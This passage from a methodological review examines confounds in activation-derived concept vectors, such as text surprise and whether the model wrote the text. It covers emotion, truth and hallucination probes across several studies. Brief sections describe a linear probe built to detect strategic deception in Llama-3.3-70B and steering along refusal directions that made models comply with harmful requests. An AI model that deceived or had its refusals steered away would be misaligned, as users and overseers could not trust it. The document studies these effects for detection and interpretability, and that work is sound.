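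The same study has an easier check that transfers well to emotions. One of its probes uses only the incidental properties, not the vectors' content. A researcher could try to tell sad stories from calm ones using only their average surprise and length. If that works nearly as well as the emotion probe, the emotion probe's accuracy is weak evidence that it detects sadness.

Researchers can prevent some gaps by generating both groups of texts at the same temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At low temperature, a model favours its most probable tokens and so produces less surprising text. This effect also builds up as the text gets longer. When Asvin G. and Lindsey let the base model continue web text, its output entropy stayed roughly flat at the standard temperature of 1 but fell steadily at lower ones. Discarding the first fifty tokens of a story therefore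 wouldn't remove the effect.

### Keeping the text and changing the instruction

Another way to balance the groups is to use the same text in both. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, did this to find a direction for deception in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using a dataset from Zou and colleagues. The user tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. In both cases the model's reply is the same true statement, taken from an existing dataset, such as "The blue whale is the largest animal on earth". The researchers train a probe to tell the two conditions apart, leaving out the last five tokens of the reply so that the sentence could still end truthfully or deceptively at every token they use.

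The two groups have the same words, style, length and writer, so none of these can separate them. The probability the model assigns to each token can still differ between the groups, because it depends on the context. After an instruction to be dishonest, the model may assign more probability to odd statements, which makes a plain remark about whales slightly less likely. Dropping the end of the sentence, where a truth and a lie would diverge most, should remove much of this gap. Comparing the probabilities of the remaining tokens under both instructions would show how much is left.

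The instruction is now the only difference, which creates a new confound. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that their probe responded much more to honest answers in situations that invite deception than to answers in ordinary chats. They think it probably detects, in part, whether the scenario is about deception. The training texts also contain no actual deception, so the direction can represent at most an intention to deceive.

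To apply this design to emotions, a researcher would tell a model to write sadly or calmly and then have it read the same neutral paragraph in both cases. That could find a direction for being about to express sadness. It couldn't replace the story method, because a story's sadness comes from its events, and this design keeps the content of the text constant.

Researchers can also balance an incidental feature by assigning it at random. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) uses multiple-choice questions with two options, A and B, and records the activation at the letter of the chosen answer. If the answers that show a trait were always A, the direction might represent only the letter. The study therefore randomises which letter goes with the trait, so the letter cancels out of the difference of means.

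Randomising which answer is labelled A and which is labelled B doesn't cancel surprise. Suppose the questions are about a desire for power, and the model assigns a low probability to an assistant choosing the power-seeking answer. That answer's letter is then the surprising one, whether it is A or B. Randomising works for features that a researcher can assign independently of the concept, but surprise depends on the answer's meaning and the model's predictions.

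### Removing unwanted directions afterwards

If the texts already exist, a researcher can try to clean the direction. Sofroniew and colleagues do this by finding the largest directions of variation in neutral text, enough to cover half the variance, and removing them. Whether this removes surprise depends on how much the neutral texts differ in surprise.

Suppose the topics of the neutral texts produce a variance of 1 along each of three axes, and surprise again shifts activations by 2 units per nat along a fourth. If the average surprise of the texts has a standard deviation of 1 nat, the variance along the fourth axis is 4 out of a total of 7, which is more than half, so the procedure removes only the surprise axis. If the standard deviation is only 0.1 nats, the variance along that axis is 0.04, and the procedure removes two topic axes but not the surprise axis.

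Surprise changes sharply from token to token, but averaging over a text removes much of this variation. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* uses one average activation for each of 40 neutral stories, so it can find at most 39 directions, and surprise can affect them only to the extent that its average differs between stories. The same model wrote both the emotion stories and the neutral ones, so the neutral stories can't be used to identify how that model's prose differs from anyone else's.

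The format of the neutral texts may matter too. For *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell had Claude write 500 neutral dialogues, five on each of the 100 story topics, and screened them for emotional content. The dialogues use the labels "Human" and "Assistant", whereas the emotion stories are plain prose. If the direction of surprise changes with the format, cleaning with dialogues could fail to remove the surprise in stories.

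Sofroniew and colleagues got the same qualitative findings without the cleaning. This could be because surprise had little effect on their vectors to begin with, or because the cleaning failed to remove that effect.

A more targeted approach is to measure the direction of surprise and remove that. The researcher sorts activations by surprise, takes the direction $\hat w$ from the low end to the high end, and subtracts the concept vector's component along it:

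$$v' = v - (v \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

In the original example, the subtraction recovers the true concept for any surprise gap, but only because the two axes are orthogonal. Suppose instead that the concept lies along (1, 0) and surprise along (0.6, 0.8). With no gap, the difference of means is the true concept, and the subtraction turns it into (0.64, −0.48), which lowers its cosine with the true concept from 1 to 0.8. With a gap of 1 nat, the difference of means is (2.2, 1.6), with a cosine of 0.81. The subtraction again gives (0.64, −0.48), so it doesn't help in this case either.

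Such an overlap is plausible for some emotions. Fear often concerns unexpected events, and a model that represents a character's shock may use some of the same computation that registers an unlikely token. The "surprised" vector of Sofroniew and colleagues promotes words beginning with "shock" and "stun", so it relates to people being surprised, but nobody knows how close it is to the model's representation of how unlikely a token was. Reporting results with and without the subtraction would at least show whether a conclusion depends on it.

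The researcher also has to measure surprise on the right text, because Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the surprise directions for the chat model's own answers had negative cosines with the base model's surprise directions on web text. At a cosine of −0.2, removing the web-text direction would leave 98 percent of the surprise component's length. A single direction also can't capture all of surprise, because surprise follows a curve, and each further direction the researcher removes may take away more of the concept.

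*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), a study of how LLaMA-2 models represent whether a statement is true, restates a theorem by Belrose and colleagues. If two groups have the same mean activation, no linear classifier can tell them apart better than one that ignores the activations, for the usual measures of error. Removing the difference of means between high-surprise and low-surprise text therefore deletes all linearly readable information about which group a text belongs to. This guarantee covers only that division into two groups, linear classifiers, and texts like those in the sample. If every sad text is surprising and every calm one is predictable, the subtraction also deletes all linearly readable information about whether a text is sad or calm.

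Marks and Tegmark also describe a correction that multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix. This reduces the weight of axes along which texts in the same group vary a lot. In the example with a gap of 1 nat, the difference of means is (1, 2). If the variance within each group is 0.25 along the concept axis and 4 along the surprise axis, the corrected direction is (4, 0.5), and its cosine with the concept axis rises from 0.45 to 0.99.

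This correction works only when surprise varies widely within each group and the concept doesn't. It also needs many texts, since nine stories per emotion are too few to reliably estimate a covariance matrix for thousands of coordinates. Marks and Tegmark recommend the correction for classifying texts from the same source as the training texts. They use the plain difference of means for other sources and for steering.

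### Text that varies in likelihood but not in truth

True statements tend to be more probable than false ones, so a direction for truth could really be a direction for likelihood. To test this, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called "likely" that varies likelihood and has nothing to do with truth. They had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens without a prompt, and ended each one with either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. One passage, which reads like a market report on knitted sweaters, ends with the unfinished phrase "the latent demand outlook for", where "for" is the likely token.

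Probes trained on this dataset did poorly at recognising true statements, except on statements such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", where truth and log probability had a correlation of 0.95. On other datasets, especially those where true statements are less probable than false ones, they did worse than chance. Negated sentences are the clearest case, because after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. For negated statements about cities, the correlation between truth and log probability was −0.63. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised much better in the two larger models, so those models represent something about truth beyond likelihood.

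The steering results were less clear. The researchers showed the models a statement about a Spanish word, shifted the activations at its end, and measured whether the models' verdicts changed. In the table, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the models called false statements true as confidently as they do true ones, or the reverse. All the directions are differences of means.

| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
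|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| The same plus negated statements | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction that contains no information about truth made the 70-billion-parameter model accept false statements more readily than one of the truth directions did. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and probability nearly coincide for the Spanish words, but they list it as an open question. In any case, successful steering doesn't rule out that a direction also represents likelihood, especially when the concept and likelihood go together in the test texts.

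This affects the honesty direction of Herbster and colleagues. Steering with it raised Llama-3.3-70B's score on MASK, a standard honesty benchmark, from 53.6 to 81.2 percent. An honesty direction should raise the score, but a direction that just pulls the model back towards its most familiar way of answering might do so too, because the default assistant is also honest. Steering at the same strength with a direction computed from likely and unlikely text would be a useful comparison.

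The table also suggests combining statements with their negations as a further control. True statements about cities are more probable than false ones (a correlation of 0.85), while true negated statements are less probable than false ones. Training on both therefore cancels part of the surprise gap, and the combined direction changed the models' verdicts more in all four columns. An analogous set for emotions would include some texts in which sadness is predictable and others in which it is unexpected. The method isn't reliable, though. When Marks and Tegmark combined statements that one number is larger than another with statements that it is smaller, the effect of steering on the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 0.71 to 0.26 in one direction and from 0.79 to 0.53 in the other, and they couldn't explain why.

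Researchers could build an emotional counterpart of the "likely" dataset from a model's own stories and measure the cosine similarity between the resulting direction and each emotion vector. However, the original dataset changes only the last token, and a token that the model ranks 100th stands out more abruptly than a paragraph in someone else's style. A low cosine similarity would rule out simple sensitivity to odd words, but the vectors could still depend on familiarity that builds up over a story.

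## Experiments that cross the writer with the model probed

To test whether reading its own stories distorts a model's emotion vectors, a researcher needs at least two models that each write stories and each read both collections. If only one model read both, its vectors would probably differ between the collections, but this wouldn't prove much, because one writer may describe fear more vividly than the other, which would affect any reader.

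Call the models A and B, and let $y_{AB}$ be some score for the directions that model A yields when it reads B's stories. The simplest way to describe the score for reader $r$ and writer $w$ is

$$y_{rw} = m + R_r + W_w + s\,[r = w]$$

Here $m$ is the overall level, $R_r$ is how well the reader does on any stories, and $W_w$ is how well the writer's stories work for any reader. The bracket equals 1 when the reader wrote the stories and 0 otherwise, so $s$ is the extra amount that appears only with self-written text. Adding the two self-written scores and subtracting the other two gives the self-match effect:

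$$(y_{AA} + y_{BB}) - (y_{AB} + y_{BA}) = 2s$$

Each reader and each writer appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so their general strengths cancel. Half the total is the average advantage a model gets from reading its own text.

Differences in reader skill and story quality cancel only if their effects are additive. Suppose instead that a score is the reader's skill times the quality of the stories, and that model A has a skill of 0.8 and writes stories of quality 0.5, while model B has a skill of 1.0 and writes stories of quality 0.9. A and B then score 0.4 and 0.9 on their own stories, and 0.72 and 0.5 on each other's. This gives a self-match effect of 0.08, although neither model benefits from having written the text. With a third model, one could check whether stronger readers also have a larger advantage on better stories when another model wrote them.

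Asvin G. and Lindsey used a similar design to measure output entropy. For concept directions, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* appears to be the only published study that fills all four cells. Its researchers knew of no earlier test of how the stories affect the result.

### Apertus and Gemma reading each other's stories

The study used Apertus-8B, whose developers also publish its training data, and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote 1,539 stories, nine for each of the 171 emotions, from a prompt close to the one in the Claude study. Each model then read both its own stories and the other's. The researchers computed emotion vectors at 31 layers of Apertus and 40 layers of Gemma. At every layer, they correlated the first axis of variation with human ratings of valence and the second with ratings of arousal.

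The table gives the highest correlation in each cell according to the paper's layer-by-layer results, with the layer in brackets.

| Model reading | Writer of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.723 (23) | 0.209 (1) |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.761 (31) | 0.448 (26) |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.794 (13) | 0.205 (40) |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.830 (16) | 0.425 (36) |

The researchers didn't calculate a self-match effect, but their figures are enough to work it out. For valence, it is (0.723 + 0.830) − (0.761 + 0.794), or −0.002. For arousal, it is (0.209 + 0.425) − (0.448 + 0.205), or about −0.02.

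The arousal peaks given in the paper's text are 0.17 and 0.45 for Apertus and 0.21 and 0.41 for Gemma, which would make the effect −0.08. Two of these are not the highest values in the layer-by-layer results. The 0.17 is from layer 18 of Apertus, but layer 1 is higher, and the 0.41 is from layer 31 of Gemma, but layer 36 is higher. Ignoring layer 1 might be sensible, since the model has hardly processed the words by then. With layer 1 left out and Gemma's layer 36 value used, the effect is −0.06. The valence peaks in the text are 0.72 and 0.76 for Apertus and 0.79 and 0.83 for Gemma, so the effect is zero.

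None of these values differs clearly from zero. With 171 emotions, a correlation near 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.07. If the errors in the four cells were independent, the standard error of the self-match effect would be about 0.14 for arousal and 0.06 for valence. The true standard errors are probably smaller because every cell uses the same emotions and ratings, but the study could easily have missed a self-match advantage of a few hundredths per model.

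The writer had a much larger effect on arousal than on valence. Gemma's stories raised the arousal correlation by 0.24 when Apertus read them and by 0.22 when Gemma did, and raised the valence correlation by about 0.04 in both models. Gemma did better on its own stories because of the stories themselves, since Apertus also did better on them. A researcher who had tested only Gemma might have credited the improvement to self-written text.

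The researchers draw the same conclusion. They suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of arousal, but they haven't analysed the content. Gemma's stories are also shorter, averaging about 144 words (range 81 to 298), compared with about 215 (range 65 to 665) for Apertus's. Since each vector averages over all the tokens of a story, long passages with little feeling could weaken the vectors from Apertus's stories.

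### What the peak correlations can miss

Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the drop in output entropy on self-written text grows with model size. One would therefore expect a result near zero from small models even if familiarity matters in large ones, so this result is weak evidence about a model like Claude.

The score also detects familiarity only if it affects some emotions more than others. Finding the main axes removes whatever all the emotion vectors share, so these correlations wouldn't change if reading its own prose shifted all of Gemma's vectors by the same amount.

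Two directions can agree equally well with human ratings and still point different ways. The researchers don't report the cosine between the vectors from the two collections, which would measure how closely they align. They also didn't steer either model, and they had no human-written stories. They say a set of texts from neither model would be a stronger control.

Comparing peaks hides differences between layers as well. Apertus reached its valence peak at layer 23 on its own stories and at layer 31 on Gemma's. If one compares the collections at fixed layers instead, the self-match effect for valence depends heavily on which layers one picks:

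| Layers compared | Apertus, own minus Gemma's | Gemma, own minus Apertus's | Self-match effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 23, Gemma 13 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Apertus 31, Gemma 13 | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| Apertus 20, Gemma 12 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 1.12 |
| Average over all layers | −0.04 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The large value in the third row comes from a pattern that the researchers don't discuss. In both models, the valence correlation first passes 0.6 at an earlier layer on self-written stories, at layer 20 instead of 22 in Apertus and at layer 4 instead of 13 in Gemma. Perhaps a model needs less processing to work out the emotion in prose like its own.

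There are more ordinary explanations, though. Gemma's stories had the higher valence correlation at layer 1 in both models, so their vocabulary may give Gemma an early advantage unrelated to having written them. The remaining evidence is the two-layer lead in Apertus, which could be chance.

Some of the jumps may also be an artefact of looking only at the first axis. When Gemma read Apertus's stories, the correlation between its first axis and valence rose from 0.06 at layer 12 to 0.79 at layer 13, although the arrangement of its emotion vectors changed only gradually between layers. Valence may have been on the second axis at layer 12 and moved to the first because it then accounted for slightly more of the variation. Measuring how well the whole set of vectors predicts valence would avoid this problem.

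Another weakness of the design is that the stories cover 100 topics but each emotion has only nine stories, so no emotion can appear with every topic. A table caption mentions nine stories per topic, which could mean that all the stories for an emotion share one topic. Each emotion vector would then reflect its topic as well, and if both writers used the same topic for the same emotion, the two collections would give more similar results than they should.

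### Whether the valence axis depends on the writer

The researchers conclude that who wrote the stories affects the valence axis but not the overall arrangement of the emotions. If so, this matters in practice because probing and steering both use a particular direction.

The researchers compared the arrangements in every pair of a model's layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two sets of vectors are laid out, regardless of which way they point. In Apertus, layers 2 to 11 had nearly the same arrangement, layers 12 to 21 formed a transition, and the remaining layers formed another stable group. Gemma changed smoothly, and every pair of its layers scored at least 0.73. These patterns were similar for both collections, so the researchers call the space of emotions "corpus-invariant".

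The researchers measured the valence axis's consistency by taking the cosine between its directions at different layers. When Apertus read its own stories, no two layers had a cosine above 0.49 in absolute value, and the researchers think the axis may be mostly noise. When Apertus read Gemma's stories, layers 2 to 11 agreed better, with cosines of 0.35 to 0.57. Gemma's axes were also more consistent across layers on its own stories than on Apertus's. Gemma's stories therefore gave cleaner axes in both models, which again looks like an effect of the writer rather than of a match between writer and reader.

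But all these comparisons are between layers within one collection, so a model could keep one arrangement through all its layers on Apertus's stories and a different one on Gemma's, and still produce similar patterns of CKA scores. The patterns weren't identical either, as the lowest score in Apertus was 0.33 on its own stories and 0.58 on Gemma's. Similarly, the main axis can be consistent without tracking valence closely. In layers 2 to 11 of Apertus, where the axis was most consistent, its correlation with valence was only about 0.09 on Gemma's stories.

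Comparing the two collections at the same layer of the same model would answer both questions. The researchers have published their code and stories, so others could do this without writing new text.

### Changing only who writes the prompts

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters which model writes the instructions in the opposite-prompt procedure. They extracted vectors for ten personality traits, such as outgoing and solitary. In the main experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts. For the test, they replaced it with three sizes of Qwen2.5, steered LLaMA-3-8B with the resulting vectors, and scored its answers on PersonalityBench, a test of how well a model expresses a given personality.

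| Writer of the prompts | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1B-Instruct | 8.93 |

Prompting the model to adopt the personality scored 8.39, and fine-tuning it scored 9.61. All four sets of prompts therefore gave useful vectors, but the sets from more capable writers gave better ones.

This comparison can't show a self-match effect, because LLaMA wrote none of the prompts and the activations come from self-written answers in every row. The rows differ in the quality of the instructions, and perhaps in how clearly the answers express the trait. Those differences alone moved the score by 0.67. If a future study finds a gap of that size between self-written and other-model text, it will have to rule out the possibility that one writer was better at the task.

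Feng and colleagues don't report the cosine similarities between the vectors from different prompt writers, so the weaker prompts may have produced a different direction or much the same direction with more noise.

### Activations from writing and from reading

Jihoon Jeong compared writing with reading in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* by measuring the average cosine between the vectors for different emotions. A lower value means the emotions are easier to tell apart.

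| Model | Writing its own stories | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B, assistant-trained | 0.357 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, assistant-trained | 0.441 | 0.596 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 0.633 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant-trained | 0.493 | 0.606 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.531 | 0.630 |
| Mistral 7B, assistant-trained | 0.442 | 0.601 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.439 | 0.597 |

Writing separated the emotions better in all seven cases, by 0.147 on average. Familiarity could be one reason. If so, the advantage should be larger in assistant-trained models, because assistant training makes models more familiar with their own text. The advantage was much larger in Llama 3.2 (0.155 against 0.035), slightly larger in Llama 3.1, and the same in Mistral.

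The number of texts could explain part of the advantage. Jeong subtracted the same neutral average from every emotion's average. If the activations were pure noise and each average used the same number of texts, this shared subtraction alone would produce a mean cosine of about 0.5 between the vectors. With three passages per emotion, noise may well keep the reading vectors from separating. The writing vectors had ten stories per emotion, but Jeong used five prompt templates and the model always picked its most likely token, so only five stories would be different unless something else in the prompts varied.

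Jeong tested the difference for statistical significance in SmolLM2 by leaving out one text at a time, which gave ten values for writing and three for reading. The two sets did not overlap, so the p-value was 0.007, the lowest possible for sets of these sizes. This overstates the significance, because the test assumes independent values and these came from almost the same texts.

In a follow-up, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) tested whether writing and reading arrange the emotions in the same way. Jeong measured the distance between every pair of emotions under each method, then computed the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. It was 0.091 for Mistral 7B and 0.355 for Llama 3.1 8B. When different models read the same passages, the correlations were between 0.74 and 0.92 for the five model families with usable vectors.

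Results from two models reading the same text correlated far more strongly than results from one model when writing and when reading. This fits the view that the texts largely determine the result. However, Jeong's two methods also differed in the layer, the token position and the average subtracted, so the low correlations can't be due to the texts alone.

Changing details of the writing method had an even larger effect. When Jeong changed eight settings at once, the correlation between the old and new arrangements fell to 0.019 for Mistral and 0.033 for Llama. One change was to use a single randomly sampled story per prompt instead of ten, so much of the disagreement may be noise. The paper also describes one of the two conditions inconsistently, as using reduced numerical precision in one place and full precision in another.

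Storing each model's numbers with 8 bits instead of 16, with all eight settings unchanged, lowered the agreement to 0.215 in Mistral and 0.527 in Llama. Jeong treats this drop as the effect of precision on how the model represents emotions. But a model with less precise numbers will probably also write different stories, so the comparison changes both the writer and the reader. Having both versions read both sets of stories would separate the two effects, as it does for Apertus and Gemma.

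### Experiments with part of the design

Some studies vary who wrote the text but use only one model to process it. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) has a model process its own answer and a reference answer to each prompt, and averages the activations over each answer. It then subtracts the average for the model's own answer from the average for the reference answer, which gives a direction from the model's own text towards the reference text. The researchers add this direction to the activations while training on the reference answers, so that these answers are closer to what the model would write.

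A difference between writers easily becomes a direction in a model's activations. But if only one model reads the two writers' answers, we can't tell how much of that direction represents text the model didn't write and how much represents other differences, such as better or longer answers. If a second model read the same answers and produced a similar contrast, the direction would more likely reflect the answers themselves than whether the first model wrote them.

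*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a full crossing, though it studies text familiar from training instead of self-written text. They extracted a direction for refusing requests from each of seven safety datasets. One of their models, Tülu-3-8B, had trained on three of the datasets. The other, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, starts from the same base model and isn't known to have trained on any of them. Their score combines how often steering could make a model comply with harmful requests and how often it could make the model refuse harmless ones.

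The published scores average 0.96 for Tülu on the datasets it had trained on and 0.89 on the rest. The gap is slightly larger for Llama, which averages 0.91 and 0.82, although it should be smaller if training had made those datasets especially useful to Tülu. The best comparison is within CoCoNot, because Tülu had trained on only part of it. Tülu scored 0.924 with the part it had trained on and 0.928 with the other part, while Llama scored 0.867 and 0.887. As with Gemma's stories, the useful datasets seem to be useful to both models. However, these directions come from the last token of each request, before the model writes or reads an answer, so a familiar style of answer couldn't have affected the activations directly.

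In other studies, the writer and the reader change together. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) had versions of OLMo-3-7B from different points in training write text for traits such as evil and humor, then recorded each version's vectors from its own text. An early version's vector therefore reflects both its poorer prose and its less developed representations. The cosine similarity between the earliest usable vectors and those from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Having the final version read the early version's text would show how much of the difference comes from the prose.

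Despite the low cosine, vectors from early in training could still steer the finished chat model towards the trait. So a direction from a model's own text could differ a good deal from one based on other people's text, and both could still work for steering. A study could miss this difference if it reported only steering scores, or overstate its importance if it reported only cosines.

### How high a cosine to expect

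Hollowell used only one set of stories, which doesn't show how much the vectors would change with a different writer. To measure this, a researcher can compute the cosine between a model's vectors from stories it wrote and its vectors from stories another model wrote. Interpreting the result also requires a baseline, which is the cosine between vectors from two sets of stories by the same writer.

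This depends on how much the individual texts agree. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures it as the average cosine between the activation difference for each pair of examples and the steering vector, which is the mean of those differences. In large samples, the square of this number is roughly the average cosine $\kappa$ between two individual differences. If all the differences have about the same length, the directions from two separate sets of $n$ differences by the same writer have an expected cosine of

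$$\frac{n\kappa}{1 + (n-1)\kappa}$$

Suppose the average agreement with the steering vector is 0.45, so that $\kappa$ is about 0.2. With nine stories per emotion, as in the study of Apertus and Gemma, vectors from two sets of stories by the same writer would have an expected cosine of only 0.69. A cosine of 0.69 between vectors from Apertus's stories and Gemma's would therefore be no sign that the writer mattered. With 1,200 stories per emotion, as in the Claude study, the expected cosine is above 0.99, so a value of 0.69 between two writers would indicate a large difference. Researchers can estimate the expected value from their own data by splitting each writer's stories in half and comparing the vectors from the two halves.

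## Whether probes carry over between self-written, other-model and human text

Testing every combination of writer and reader requires several models and a new collection of stories from each. A transfer test is simpler. A researcher trains a probe on one writer's texts and runs it unchanged on another's. The probe should work on both if it detects the concept, but do worse on the other writer's texts if it relies on how familiar the training texts were to the model.

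The emotion vectors from Claude's stories pick out passages that fit each emotion in documents people wrote, so they have passed a loose test of whether they carry over to human text. Researchers have tested probes for truth and for hallucination more strictly. A model hallucinates when it states something false or something its source doesn't support. These concepts suit stricter tests because people can check a claim against a reference, but have no reference for how sad a story is.

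### Two ways a probe can fail

Suppose a probe for truth gives a model's own true statements an average score of 1 and its false ones an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. If the probe labels statements scoring above 0.5 as true and the rest as false, it is right 84 percent of the time. If another writer's style adds 1 to every score, the true statements average 2 and the false ones 1. The probe then labels nearly everything true, and its accuracy falls to 58 percent.

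But the chance that a random true statement outscores a random false one, known as the AUC, is 92 percent for both writers. Moving the threshold to 1.5 fully restores the probe's accuracy.

The other kind of failure is harder to repair. If the false statements in the training texts were also less predictable than the true ones, the probe may have learned to detect predictability. When another writer's false statements are as predictable as the true ones, the probe no longer ranks them correctly, so the AUC falls too and no choice of threshold can fix the problem. Accuracy at a fixed threshold therefore isn't enough to tell the two failures apart.

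Either failure could have a cause other than familiarity, because a change of writer often brings a change of topic, length or format, and the errors themselves may be of a different kind. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, sorts test collections by how their errors arose. Natural errors are ones a model made while doing an ordinary task. Semi-natural errors are also the model's own, but researchers provoked them, for instance by withholding the document it needed. Synthetic errors are ones people inserted on purpose, and a detector that finds them won't necessarily find natural ones. Comparing a model's natural errors with errors inserted into human text therefore changes both the writer and the kind of error.

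Successful transfer can also be misleading. If false statements happen to be shorter in both collections, a probe that detects only length will still transfer. If both writers are chat models, the second model's text may be almost as familiar to the probed model as its own, so the test hardly varies familiarity.

### Early tests on true and false statements

The first tests, in 2023, used models that are now old and small. For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. Most came from tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" had a false version that gave the number as 34. They trained a small neural network to classify the statements as true or false from the activations of Meta's OPT-6.7B.

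They then had OPT write its own statements by continuing a true one, always choosing the most probable next token. After they removed everything that wasn't a factual claim, 245 statements remained. Three people checked these on the web and found 48.6 percent of them true.

| Layer of OPT (of 32) | Assembled statements on a new topic | OPT's own statements | OPT's own, after adjusting the threshold | AUC on OPT's own |
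|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65% | 56% | 65% | 0.66 |
| 20 | 71% | 60% | 66% | 0.72 |
| 24 | 69% | 61% | 70% | 0.74 |
| 28 | 65% | 64% | 71% | 0.76 |
| 32 | 64% | 62% | 71% | 0.76 |

At layer 20, the best layer for the assembled statements, accuracy was 11 points lower on statements OPT wrote itself. Much of this loss could be repaired by changing the classifier's threshold. The classifier called about 70 percent of OPT's statements true, so Azaria and Mitchell used 30 percent of the statements to choose a higher threshold and tested it on the rest. With the new threshold, accuracy at the last two layers in the table was higher than on the assembled statements. The test used only about 170 statements, giving a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the safest reading is that those layers showed no clear loss.

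Azaria and Mitchell say the classifier labeled too many statements true because the statements were less clear-cut. For example, the judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but it is true in winter. Predictability could have had the same effect. OPT had picked the most probable token at every step, so its statements were very predictable to it, and a classifier that rated predictable text as truer would label too many of them true.

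Some of their examples count against this. The classifier gave "The Earth is flat" a score of 0.03 and "The world is round and rotates" a score of 0.62, although OPT assigned the flat-Earth sentence a much higher probability. But a few examples can't rule out a smaller influence.

Azaria and Mitchell tested only one direction of transfer. They chose not to train on OPT's own statements because the classifier might then learn which types of sentence OPT usually gets right.

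### Sampled errors and inserted errors

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes transfer in both directions. They had Llama-2-13B summarise news articles, continue conversations using a given fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. Annotators marked every stretch of text that the source didn't support, even if it was true.

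The comparison texts came from people. For the news task, editors had put errors into human-written summaries. For the other two tasks, the researchers left the human text unchanged and altered the source so that it no longer supported it. For example, one reply calls Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century, but the altered source describes him as one of the least well known.

| Task | Llama's own texts | Share with an error | Human texts | Share with an error |
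|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 4,684 | 28% | 1,778 | 50% |
| Conversations | 924 | 70% | 2,846 | 50% |
| Restaurants | 4,998 | 54% | 9,950 | 50% |

The F1 scores below are for a probe that combines activations from all layers to predict whether a text contains any error. F1 combines the share of faulty texts that the probe flags with the share of flagged texts that are faulty. The first word in each heading is the training text and the second is the test text.

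| Task | Llama to Llama | Human to Llama | Llama to human | Human to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Conversations | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Restaurants | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

F1 scores should be compared with guessing, because calling every text faulty scores well when most texts are faulty. On Llama's own texts, random guessing at the best rate achieved an F1 of 0.43 for news summaries, 0.79 for conversations and 0.71 for restaurant descriptions. Compared with these baselines, the probes trained on human text were useful on the news summaries, barely better than guessing on the conversations, and no better than guessing on the restaurant descriptions.

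The probes trained on Llama's text did well on human text in two of the three tasks, with F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.94. Half of the human texts were faulty, so labeling all of them faulty would score 0.67. The news probe scored only 0.17. If everything it flagged was faulty, it found only about a tenth of the faulty summaries. It was trained on summaries that were mostly free of errors, so its threshold may have been too high, but an F1 score at one threshold can't confirm that. CH-Wang and colleagues suspect that differences between the two sets of annotation instructions also contributed.

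Surprise might explain why transfer from Llama's text to human text worked better in two tasks. When the source contradicts a human reply, Llama is likely to have given the contradicting word a low probability. Llama's own errors can't be surprising in this way, because CH-Wang and colleagues restricted it to its two most probable tokens at each step. A probe trained on altered sources could do well by detecting unexpected words, but it would find few of them in Llama's own text. Training on Llama's own errors makes that shortcut much less useful, which would be an advantage of self-written text.

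CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but the result from one of their baselines is consistent with it. A detector that used only the average log probability of Llama's text scored 0.64, 0.81 and 0.72 on the three tasks. All three scores are within 0.02 of those for the probes trained on human text. This similarity is only suggestive, because two detectors can have the same score while flagging different texts, and on two of the tasks both scored close to chance.

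### Changing the writer and little else

A fairer test keeps the questions, the format and the kind of error the same. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with five chat models from four families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model wrote long answers to factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for every name, date and citation in the answers and labelled each one as supported or made up.

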